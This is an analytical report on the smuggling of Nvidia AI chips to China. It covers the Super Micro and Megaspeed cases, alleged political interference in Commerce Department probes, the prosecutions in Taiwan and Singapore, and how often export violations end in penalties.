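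A better check is to open the server and turn it on. Software can read an identification number from an Nvidia data-centre chip itself, and an inspector can compare it with the manufacturer's records. This takes time, electricity and trained staff, but inspectors need to test only a sample. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, turning on 20 chosen at random gives an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Checking the label on every box would miss all the dummies if the labels matched the list. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a dishonest host would offer only real servers.

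Banks and Warren asked the Commerce Department to pause chip licences for China and Southeast Asia until BIS had verified users independently and in person. Independent checks would help against a friendly auditor, but what inspectors do on site matters just as much. The December inspection was in person, and dummies had been prepared for it. In Nanchang, Robert Hitt found the half-assembled press only because he insisted on seeing it.

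### The indictment of 8 December 2026

Prosecutors expanded the case with a superseding indictment, which replaced the earlier one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, alongside Liaw and Chang. Sun had already pleaded guilty. The new indictment also links the orders to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026) reports that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially connected Megaspeed with chip smuggling.

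The alleged events began with another compliance hold, which Super Micro placed on Megaspeed in late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Sun told Liaw that Super Micro would not deal directly with Megaspeed because Megaspeed would fail the compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Prosecutors say Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, used his companies to hide who the orders were for, and coordinated shipment to China.

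Liaw was friendly and eager for sales in his messages to Shao. On 1 April 2025 he thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In July, the month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, he asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" Three months later he sent Shao a screenshot of a New York Times article about Megaspeed's former head and the possible sale of banned chips to China, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji.

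If the messages are genuine, they are strong evidence that Liaw knew he was getting around Super Micro's compliance staff, but weaker evidence that he knew the servers would go to China, the point that matters most for the main charge. Megaspeed is in Singapore, so a defence lawyer could argue that Liaw broke company rules to win an order he thought was for a data centre there. Prosecutors can point to the alleged messages about delivery locations in China and to the dummies, which would have had no purpose if the real servers were still in the warehouse.

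The other two charges are conspiracy to smuggle and conspiracy to defraud the United States. The fraud charge can cover obstructing a government agency through deceit, even if the government loses no money. Staging dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection could fall under it.

Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors say one customer in China was a conglomerate with such ties, and that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. An AFP story in The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), goes further than McDonald and describes chips as going to the Chinese military. A customer's military ties do not prove that it used the servers for military work, and the main charge does not depend on those ties.

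Megaspeed is not a defendant and says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". Oreskovic notes that the charges do not accuse Nvidia or Jensen Huang of direct involvement.

### Pleas and trial dates

| Defendant | Alleged role | Plea | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro executive who arranged the orders | Not guilty | Awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Taiwan who helped defeat the audits | None | Fugitive |
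| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker who prepared dummies | Guilty, October 2026 | Awaiting sentence |
| Shuwei Shao | Financier and front for the buyers | None | Fugitive, believed to be in China |

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October, under a deal with prosecutors, to four counts, one more than he had faced in March. He admitted conspiring to violate the export controls, to smuggle, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The export count carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud counts carry up to five years each.

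Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the judge is due to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027 and that the details of any cooperation are undisclosed. The long wait would make sense if Sun is going to testify, because judges often delay sentencing cooperating witnesses until after the trial. Jurors may not treat his plea as proof of Liaw's guilt, but they could weigh his testimony.

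Liaw was free on bail soon after his arrest, UNB reported. His trial was set for November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena issued to Super Micro that could matter to his defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

The Washington Times (2026) suggested that the government's decision to allow some H200 sales to China might make the case harder to prosecute. The decision should cause less trouble here than in the Houston case, because the servers allegedly included B200s as well as H100s and H200s. The B200's total processing performance is far above the new policy's limit, so prosecutors can argue that the group sent chips to China that the government still does not allow companies to sell there.

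### What Super Micro says

Super Micro has presented itself as a victim of its own staff. In March 2026 it put Liaw and Chang on leave and dropped Sun as a contractor. Liaw resigned from the board. Liang wrote to stakeholders that he was "deeply saddened and shocked", that the defendants had deceived the company, and that their alleged conduct broke its policies. The company named a new acting head of compliance, and its independent directors began an investigation with outside lawyers and consultants.

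In August the company added that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior leader throughout the period the indictment covers.

The charges partly support the company's account. Its compliance staff stopped shipments and ordered audits, and prosecutors say the dummies were meant to deceive those employees. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, calls the case a clear failure of self-policing. If the allegations are true, self-policing failed because people who wanted the sales could get compliance holds lifted. Employees at Applied Materials had also overridden a block on shipments, though they were following a checklist from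 the compliance department.

Super Micro could be punished even if it was deceived. Under American law, a company can be criminally liable for what employees do in their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit, even if they break its rules. Cadence agreed to plead guilty although staff in China had hidden the real customer from its compliance department. BIS could also seek a civil penalty under strict liability. The maximum would be about $1 billion if the penalty covered only the $510 million worth of servers. However, Super Micro is not a defendant, and a subpoena is a demand for evidence that does not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

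### The prosecution in Keelung

A separate case in Taiwan also involves Super Micro employees. After raids in June 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people on 24 August with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure". This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

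The Taiwanese case is much smaller and concerns 130 servers with B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. At eight chips per server, that would be 1,040 chips, or about 2,600 H100-equivalents if a B300 counts the same as a B200. Epoch AI attributed about 141,000 H100-equivalents to the American case.

China Economic Review does not name the laws behind the charges. Taiwan's main export law is the Foreign Trade Act, which requires a permit to export strategic high-tech goods and sets prison terms for some unauthorised shipments to restricted destinations. Prosecutors can also bring forgery charges under the Criminal Code when exporters falsify documents. They have to prove a breach of Taiwanese law, because violating the American chip rules is not in itself a crime in Taiwan.

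American prosecutors describe a scheme run from inside Super Micro and have charged nobody at Nvidia, while the Keelung charges centre on an Nvidia manager. If the court convicts Zhang, Jensen Huang's statement that he believed Nvidia had never knowingly sold to a diverter would need qualifying, because a senior manager would have known about the sales.

Taiwan's courts may also be able to try people whom American courts cannot. The United States and Taiwan have no extradition treaty, so a suspect who stays in Taiwan is unlikely to stand trial in New York. This could apply to Chang, whom the Justice Department lists as a resident of Taiwan, if he is still there.

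## Megaspeed and the Commerce Department's investigation

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company for which Liaw and Shao allegedly obtained servers, runs data centres and rents out their computing power. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. When prosecutors linked it to the Super Micro case on 8 December 2026, the company itself had not been charged. By then, senators were asking whether Commerce's leaders had held back this and other chip investigations. The department denies that they did, and much of the evidence comes from news reports citing unnamed officials.

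### A large buyer with unclear owners

Megaspeed was part of 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, until 2023. It became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS's summary of reporting by Bloomberg and the New York Times. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) cites trade records showing at least $4.8 billion of imports between June 2024 and February 2026. The periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added, but together they suggest that Megaspeed bought most of its equipment after mid-2024, at more than $200 million a month.

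C4ADS also investigated Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, selling it restricted chips without a licence would have been illegal even if the chips never left Malaysia. But C4ADS's claim is much weaker than that. A company isn't headquartered in China just because it has a Chinese shareholder or a founder who used to work for a Chinese firm.

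### Where the chips are

If Megaspeed is not a Chinese company, it could buy Nvidia's best chips for Singapore or Malaysia without a licence until November 2026. It could also generally rent them to Chinese customers over the internet. The main question for investigators is therefore whether the servers are still in data centres outside China or someone shipped them into China.

In October 2025 Nvidia told reporters that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found a small commercial cloud business that followed the rules. But Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list four months earlier. According to Fortune, Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia did this because Megaspeed would not open some boxes.

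The Information's report on Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, implies an average price of about $31,000 a chip. At that price, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 147,000 chips, and the 50,000 or so that Nvidia could not find at first would be about a third of them. Nvidia has since said that it identified substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. The reliability of that identification depends on whether Nvidia's staff switched the servers on or only read the labels.

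The Information valued the shipments to China that Alice Huang allegedly helped arrange at $7.5 billion or more, over one and a half times Megaspeed's recorded imports. Even if all those imports went on to China, either other buyers supplied the rest or the report is wrong.

Nvidia's count and the smuggling allegations could both be right. Prosecutors say Shao used other companies to order servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Those servers would not appear on a list of what Nvidia and its partners had sold to Megaspeed, so finding everything on the list would not rule out smuggling on Megaspeed's behalf.

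### The course of the inquiry

The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026), released after a week of critical press reports, gives the two departments' own chronology. The table adds accounts from newspapers, companies and other officials.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens its investigation | Joint statement |
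| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check and interview Alice Huang | Joint statement |
| Summer 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel calls Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, after Singapore detains Alice Huang | Press report |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel e-mails the agents on the case | Unnamed officials |
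| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed | Megaspeed |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help | Singapore's government |
| Later in 2025 | Commerce pauses its work at the Justice Department's request | Unnamed sources |
| 17 November 2026 | The two departments publish their statement, confirming that Justice leads the criminal investigation | Joint statement |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce announces that it is putting Megaspeed on the Entity List | Press report |
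| 3 December 2026 | Jensen Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee | Public hearing |

Commerce says its own monitoring for diverted chips led it to Megaspeed. Up to June 2025 the case seems to have proceeded as expected, with a request for the seller's records and then a visit to the buyer. The departments have not said what the agents found there.

### Nvidia's call and e-mail

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a part in Alice Huang's detention, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026). In the weeks that followed, BIS staff had to send every request concerning Nvidia through Kessler. YAC News mentions a separate order not to name Megaspeed in outside communications. Commerce has not said who gave the instruction about Nvidia or under what authority, and Kessler did not answer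 reporters' questions about it.

In August Teter wrote directly to the agents, asking about the inquiry and saying that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The New York Times, citing unnamed current and former officials and other people familiar with the incident, reported this on 9 November 2026 in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked Kessler, their superior. Contact from a company's lawyer is otherwise normal, and the agents had asked Nvidia for records three months before. Some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case.

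The agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the e-mails. Within hours Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to an unnamed Commerce official cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). A Commerce official also said that Kessler had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. The most specific defence of Kessler therefore relies on anonymous sourcing, as the accusations do.

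On the record, a BIS spokesman said the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal transshipment. This explanation fits the e-mail better than the call, because asking whether BIS was behind the detention of a customer's chief executive is a way to get information about an investigation and does little to help it.

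Jensen Huang has since acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the affair when he called. If so, it was not his motive, but his company's chief executive still had a personal connection to the case. American officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset, according to the New York Times. She and the Chinese government deny that she was a spy, and the export case does not depend on whether she was.

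Nobody has shown that the call led to the new instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision in the case. Kessler may have had an innocent reason for it, such as wanting a single channel to Nvidia while the company negotiated with the administration that summer over licences for the H20. Even so, the instruction put a political appointee between the agents and a company whose records they needed.

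### The transfer to the Justice Department

The New York Times reported that the Commerce investigation came to "a sudden halt" late in 2025, when the case moved to the Justice Department. The joint statement gives no date for the move but places it after the end-use check of June 2025, which is consistent with a transfer in the autumn.

The Taiwanese news report *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) presents the statement as a rebuttal of claims that Nvidia's intervention had interrupted the inquiry. The departments wrote that they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they mentioned neither Teter nor Kessler and did not say that Commerce's agents had kept working without a break. The two accounts conflict less on the facts than the headlines suggest, and they differ mainly on why the case moved.

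The transfer to the Justice Department is weak evidence of interference. Only that department can prosecute, so a serious criminal case has to reach it eventually. The newspaper's own sources said that officials transferred this one quickly to protect it from any taint. If they were right, the Justice Department was repairing the damage, and the investigation lost time while Commerce's agents stopped work. The investigation continued, and a year later prosecutors in New York charged Shao with financing servers for Megaspeed.

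The pause may have affected Singapore. Its government says it asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker, citing the Washington Post. Officers from the two countries had inspected Megaspeed together three months earlier. If an order not to name the company outside the department was still in force, US officials would have found it difficult to give a useful answer.

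In the same statement, the departments defended their wider record, saying that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations. The 14 people and companies in the reseller cases described above and the three original Super Micro defendants add up to the same number. None of the 17 was Megaspeed or a known Megaspeed executive.

The departments also claimed that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but this cannot refer to total fines. Seagate's penalty under Biden was $300 million, and 18 times that is $5.4 billion. BIS's later settlements with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch total about $384 million. The departments may have compared averages or particular years, but they did not say so.

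### The delay in listing Megaspeed

Nvidia's "no sell" list is a company's private decision, whereas the Entity List binds every seller of controlled goods. The difference may have mattered here. The trade records cited by YAC News run to February 2026, eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If equipment was still arriving then, it probably came from other suppliers. (February could also just be where the records end.)

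A committee of several departments, chaired by Commerce, decides by majority vote whether to add a company to the Entity List. Commerce then publishes the resulting rule. The committee needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is, or is likely to be, involved in activity against American security or foreign policy interests.

On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that Commerce "has the pen", the Washington Examiner reported. This accusation carries more weight than most because a cabinet member made it on the record against a colleague. It leaves open whether anyone formally proposed the listing and forced a vote. Three days later President Trump neither confirmed nor denied the accusation, saying of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it".

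*Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reported that Megaspeed was not yet on the list on 17 November. Commerce announced the listing six days later, according to *Top Trump Goon Thrown to the Wolves by His Own Team* (Neal, 2026), a hostile article in The Daily Beast. The announcement came 17 months after the end-use check. By comparison, BIS listed Sophgo about three months after the first news reports about its chips.

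Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay listing a company, because a listing warns the suspect. That reason was weak for Megaspeed, since American agents had already interviewed its chief executive. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to wait, such as watching who continued to supply the company.

Listing Megaspeed earlier would have stopped openly declared sales. It would have done less to stop the orders in the December indictment, which allegedly went through other companies because Super Micro's compliance staff would not have approved Megaspeed even without a listing.

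Megaspeed told the Associated Press on 15 November that it had done nothing wrong and had hired outside lawyers to carry out an internal investigation. It also said that Alice Huang no longer held any position there.

### Other investigations that reportedly stalled

Megaspeed was one of many cases, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Four unnamed people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm told CBS that interference from Lutnick and others had frustrated investigators so much that they began passing cases to the FBI. CBS reported that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, as quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

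The number comes from one source, who said there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and other companies. The source said officials "macheted" them down after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. A former official said "cases died inside Commerce", and a Commerce official said inquiries into some high-volume exporters "just went away". Another of CBS's sources said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day.

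A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation that he had interfered in cases "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS. In an earlier CBS News story, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former employees also described a failure to act on evidence of smuggling, along with "chaos" and "micromanaging". The two stories may share sources, so one should not count as independent confirmation of the other.

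Agents also open many investigations that should be closed, for example because a supplier's odd order can turn out to be innocent or the buyer can be out of reach. Without the files, nobody outside the government can tell how many of the 50 or 60 cases were strong. Field agents in export enforcement have also long complained about headquarters. In 1995, the Los Angeles agents on the CATIC case suspected that their superiors had rejected a denial order on a pretext.

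The Super Micro case is the best test so far, because it is one of the few that the sources identified. A former law enforcement official told CBS that the case began with Commerce's export investigators and that "you don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up". The quoted remark is doubtful, because joint work is common in export cases, and Commerce and the FBI investigated Chitron together long before anyone complained about Lutnick. Commerce also remained active in the Super Micro case, since one of its officers carried out the December 2025 inspection for which the brokers had prepared dummies.

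BIS continued some chip enforcement in 2025. Its agents detained Hsu's baseboards in February, removed the relabelled chips from the New Jersey warehouse in May and took the A100s in Virginia in June. Those cases involved small American resellers and front companies. The officials quoted by CBS were talking partly about high-volume exporters, where Nvidia had much more business at stake, so these cases do not refute what they said.

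CBS's account is plausible, and the known contacts between Teter and Kessler partly support it, but the claim that dozens of cases were suppressed remains unproven. BIS's records could settle much of the question, because they should show when each case opened, when it closed and who approved the decision.

### The Senate hearings

Jensen Huang testified for more than three hours before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said that he had continued his relationship with Alice Huang after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and after he learned of her detention, according to Oreskovic. This means that Nvidia needed someone other than its chief executive in charge of its own handling of Megaspeed, though it does not show that he tried to influence the inquiry. Two weeks before he testified, Nvidia had set up an internal committee to oversee chip exports, the Washington Examiner reported.

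Huang also told senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That explanation fits a reseller like Hao Global fairly well but is less convincing for the biggest importer in the region, whose sites Nvidia's staff had visited. In their March letter to Commerce, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Banks and Warren had argued that Nvidia could not outsource its duty to check where its chips went. They cited BIS guidance that a company that avoids learning bad news about a customer is still liable, and that the avoidance counts against it in an enforcement case.

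The committee has scheduled a public hearing with Lutnick for 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear, according to Neal. Lutnick says he has "nothing to hide". His testimony would give senators their first chance to ask him under oath who restricted the agents' contacts with Nvidia and why Megaspeed's listing took so long.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

On 27 February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese citizen with fraud in a case involving a different set of servers. The two Singaporeans allegedly conspired in 2024 to assure suppliers that the servers would go only to the authorised final users. The Chinese man allegedly lied to a supplier in 2023 about which company would use its servers.

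K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's home affairs and law minister, said Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but that the government did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Prosecutors later told the court that the case involved transactions worth about $390 million.

The men are not accused of breaking American export rules, because that is not in itself a crime in Singapore. The country's strategic-goods law largely follows control lists agreed on by many governments, which do not include the American performance thresholds for AI chips. Singaporean ministers have said they have no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls but will not tolerate companies that use deception to get around those controls. Lying to a supplier to obtain goods of any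 kind is an offence under Singapore's own penal code.

In Houston, Hsu's lies to Lenovo were evidence that he knew his exports were illegal. In Singapore, the defendants are charged with lying, so prosecutors must show that they made false statements dishonestly, but do not have to show that the servers contained restricted chips or reached China. The maximum sentence for the Singapore charge is 20 years, the same as under the Export Control Reform Act.

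Fraud charges do not cover a buyer who tells the supplier the truth or whose supplier never asks. They would also be harder to prove if someone at the supplier knew the real destination, as American prosecutors allege Liaw and Chang did. The defence can also point out that the suppliers received full payment, although this does not change whether the buyer's statements were false.

In May 2025 the court adjourned the case until August to give prosecutors more time. No outlet appears to have reported a plea or verdict since, so the charges remain allegations.

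Singapore could in principle bring similar charges over Megaspeed's purchases if someone lied to the server makers about who would use the servers. Its police would need to know what the buyers told those companies and where the servers went. Many of the relevant records are in the United States, which may be why Singapore asked for help in September 2025.

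## How often violations have been punished

Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025 that China has a long history of smuggling American technology, which "has rarely resulted in criminal or civil penalties". They gave this as one of four reasons to expect large-scale chip smuggling.

The footnote to this claim cites three works: Hugo Meijer's 2016 book on the making of American export policy towards China, a 2022 CSET brief on Chinese military purchases of AI chips in 2020, and a 2023 investigation by the newspaper Nikkei Asia. The only figure given with the claim is from Nikkei, which found in customs data that more than $570 million worth of American chips went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million in 2021. The claim may still be right, but this figure can't establish it, because it covers two years of goods leaving China and doesn't measure penalties.

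Calculating how often violations have been punished would require the number of violations and the number that ended in a penalty. Only the number of penalties is public, and only in part.

### Convictions, fines and inspections

The table covers the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on all countries. Most of the figures come from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2022* and its reports for fiscal years 2023 and 2025. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* gives the figures for 2020 and 2021, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) gives the number of inspections for 2024. Fiscal years run from October to September, but the 2024 row is for the calendar year.

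| Year | Convictions | Prison (months) | Criminal fines | Civil penalties | End-use checks | Warning letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36 | – | $0.1m | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 50 | – | $2.8m | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 58 | 1,509 | $0.5m | $1.9m | 1,151 | 517 |
| 2023 | 67 | 1,779 | $1.7m | $303.4m | 1,509 | 515 |
| 2024 (calendar) | – | – | – | about $10m | over 1,440 | – |
| 2025 | 65 | 2,668 | $84.0m | $108.1m | 1,840 | 455 |

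Most of the convictions did not involve China. The 2025 report lists 63 convicted people and companies (two more cases are sealed). In 28 of the 63 cases, the goods were guns, ammunition or gun parts, mostly for Mexico and the Caribbean. Eight cases, or 13 per cent, involved goods or technology for China, or 14 cases including Hong Kong.

Five of the eight China defendants went to prison, for about 64 months combined, or 2 per cent of the year's total. None of the eight cases was about AI chips. In the closest one, Lin Chen got four months for sending chipmaking equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The eight also include Cadence, with a sentencing date of 6 August 2025.

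BIS also reported 53 "administrative enforcement actions" in fiscal 2025, but only ten included a fine. Of the 53, 29 were export bans on people whom courts had already convicted, 13 were temporary denial orders, mostly against Russian airlines, and 11 were settlements, including the ten with fines. Four of the ten fined companies had supplied Chinese firms on the Entity List, and their fines came to $101.6 million, or 94 per cent of the year's civil penalties.

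When BIS thinks it has found a violation, it usually sends a warning letter, which tells the company that it may have broken the rules but imposes no penalty. BIS sent 455 of these letters in fiscal 2025, about six for every conviction or settlement. Many probably concern paperwork errors or small shipments, so the ratio doesn't prove that BIS is lenient with smugglers.

End-use checks rose by 60 per cent between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The Chinese government had allowed no checks for more than two years when, in October 2022, BIS began threatening to restrict trade with companies it could not inspect. BIS then completed over 130 checks in China in about a year, according to Axelrod (2023), then its head of enforcement. Kurland (2024), another BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the bureau had put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List in 2023 because it could not schedule checks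 on them in time. BIS uses that list to warn exporters that it has been unable to confirm who a buyer is.

A quarter of all checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 led to follow-up action, such as a refused licence or a referral to investigators. This figure doesn't measure how often violations occur, because it includes checks that officials could not carry out, and BIS chooses whom to inspect partly on suspicion.

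None of the three annual reports gives the number of investigations BIS opened, so the share that end in a conviction is unknown. The only public figure for AI chip investigations is the estimate of 50 or 60 that CBS reported from an anonymous source.

The Justice Department's figures are not much more useful. In February 2023, the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to prosecute the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Two of its first seven cases involved China, and in both, prosecutors accused former employees of stealing company secrets. By January 2025, the force had brought 26 cases involving China, Russia and Iran, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose announcement did not break them down by country.

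### Larger fines in 2025 and 2026

BIS says it imposed about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar year 2025, compared with about $16 million in 2024. This increase is evidently the eighteen-fold rise that the two departments cited in their Megaspeed statement, although the rounded figures give a rise of about twenty-fold.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of 2024, when fines were low. In fiscal 2023 civil penalties alone came to $303 million, nearly all from Seagate. Cadence accounts for 88 per cent of the civil total for fiscal 2025. Without the largest case in each year, civil penalties still rose, but by much less, from $3.4 million in 2023 to $12.8 million in 2025.

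Peters told Congress that BIS brings in far more than it costs, citing an enforcement budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and about $279 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Nearly nine-tenths of that money came from two cases, Cadence and Hansen Helicopters. The Hansen case involved helicopter parts for the Philippines and was mainly about aviation fraud. The total overstates what companies had to pay, because BIS's two entries for Cadence add up to $173.8 million, about $33 million more than the company owed.

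Indictments are a better guide to how much enforcement has increased, because a single large company has little effect on the count. BIS counted 162 indictments and arrests in 2025, up 45 per cent from 112 the year before. Convictions have not yet risen. There were 65 in fiscal 2025, two fewer than in 2023.

Civil penalties rose again in 2026, and Kessler said they had already doubled from the previous year, according to Torres Trade Law. The Applied Materials settlement alone was more than twice the civil total for 2025. Kharon, a research firm, found that almost every case in a run of chip penalties in early 2026 involved sales to SMIC. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) put penalties and forfeitures over chip technology for China at nearly $420 million in the 12 months to May. More than 90% of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence.

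Some of the announced fines may never be paid. In April 2026 BIS settled with a California manufacturer that had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. The penalty was $1.7 million, over four times the value of the goods, but BIS suspended it (KPMG, *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations*, 2026).

CSIS concluded in September 2026 that export penalties are rising and that pending legislation could raise fines further. Carlson (2025) made a similar point after the Cadence settlement in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, which said export fines had long been tiny compared with those for foreign bribery. Both are right about the size of fines, but the evidence that BIS now punishes many more companies is much weaker.

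### A rough rate for AI chips

For AI chips there is at least an estimate of the total smuggled, so a rough rate of punishment can be worked out:

Rate = value of the smuggled chips covered by US criminal cases ÷ value of all smuggled chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. A calculation in Grunewald and Fist's endnotes implies a price of about $30,000 per chip before the smuggler's markup. The denominator is therefore about $14 billion (466,000 × $30,000), with a range of $6.3 billion to $32.6 billion.

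The top should include only goods that allegedly reached China, because the estimate leaves out shipments that agents stopped. Four cases have usable figures:

- Hsu's chips: $50 million
- The Florida group's 400 A100s: about $4 million, roughly what the group received from China
- Lui's servers: $300 million
- The Super Micro servers: at least $510 million, and at most the full $2.5 billion

The case against English, Kelly and Zheng adds nothing to the sum. Prosecutors say the three tried to order 750 servers for $170 million and then another 500, but both deals fell through, the first because of a company's compliance checks, according to Gerut. The sum also leaves out ALX Solutions and the orders for Megaspeed in the December indictment, because neither has a published total value.

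| Cases counted | Value | Share of $14 billion | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu's guilty plea only | $50m | 0.4% | 0.2–0.8% |
| Hsu's and Sun's pleas, with Super Micro at $510m | $560m | 4% | 2–9% |
| All charges and pleas, with Super Micro at $510m | $864m | 6% | 3–14% |
| All charges and pleas, with Super Micro at $2.5bn | $2,854m | 20% | 9–45% |

The second row is a generous estimate because it counts the smuggling of the servers as punished once one broker has admitted his part in the conspiracy. If all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China, the same method would raise that figure to 18 per cent. The first row is the safest figure for convictions, but it is not yet a rate of punishment in the ordinary sense because no sentence has been reported in either case.

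The value covered by charges and pleas depends heavily on the Super Micro case, and an acquittal or a collapse of the evidence there would greatly reduce it. Without that case, it is $354 million, or 2.5 per cent of the estimated total.

The price per chip matters less, since every share in the table would fall by a quarter at $40,000 per chip. Measuring in computing power gives a result close to the last row, because Epoch AI's figure for the Super Micro servers is 21 per cent of its central estimate for all smuggling.

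That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI's estimate already assumes that about a quarter of diverted computing power has been discovered. A result of around 20 per cent partly reflects that assumption. If the real discovery rate is 10 per cent, the total is larger and the charged share is smaller.

The rate will also change. About 60 per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate arrived in 2025, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer, told Gerut that most export investigations take years and that those now under way probably won't lead to charges for several more. Later cases will raise the rate's numerator, and they may also raise its denominator, the estimated amount of smuggling, as the Super Micro charges did for ChinaTalk's estimate.

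The rate measures goods, not a smuggler's chance of being caught, so one case worth $2.5 billion counts for more than hundreds of small dealers who were never charged. The number of separate violations is unknown, and the rate per smuggler could be far lower than any figure in the table.

### Whether "rarely" is right

Violations have probably led to criminal penalties only rarely. There were eight China convictions in fiscal 2025, one of the busiest years since BIS began tracking them in 2010, and these included two cases about toxins and chemicals and one about stolen trade secrets. Wu and Shih received long sentences, so punishment can be severe. But at $30,000 per chip, the median estimate for 2024 puts the value of chips smuggled that year at more than $4 billion. American prosecutors had brought none of the chip cases described above when Grunewald and Fist published their paper.

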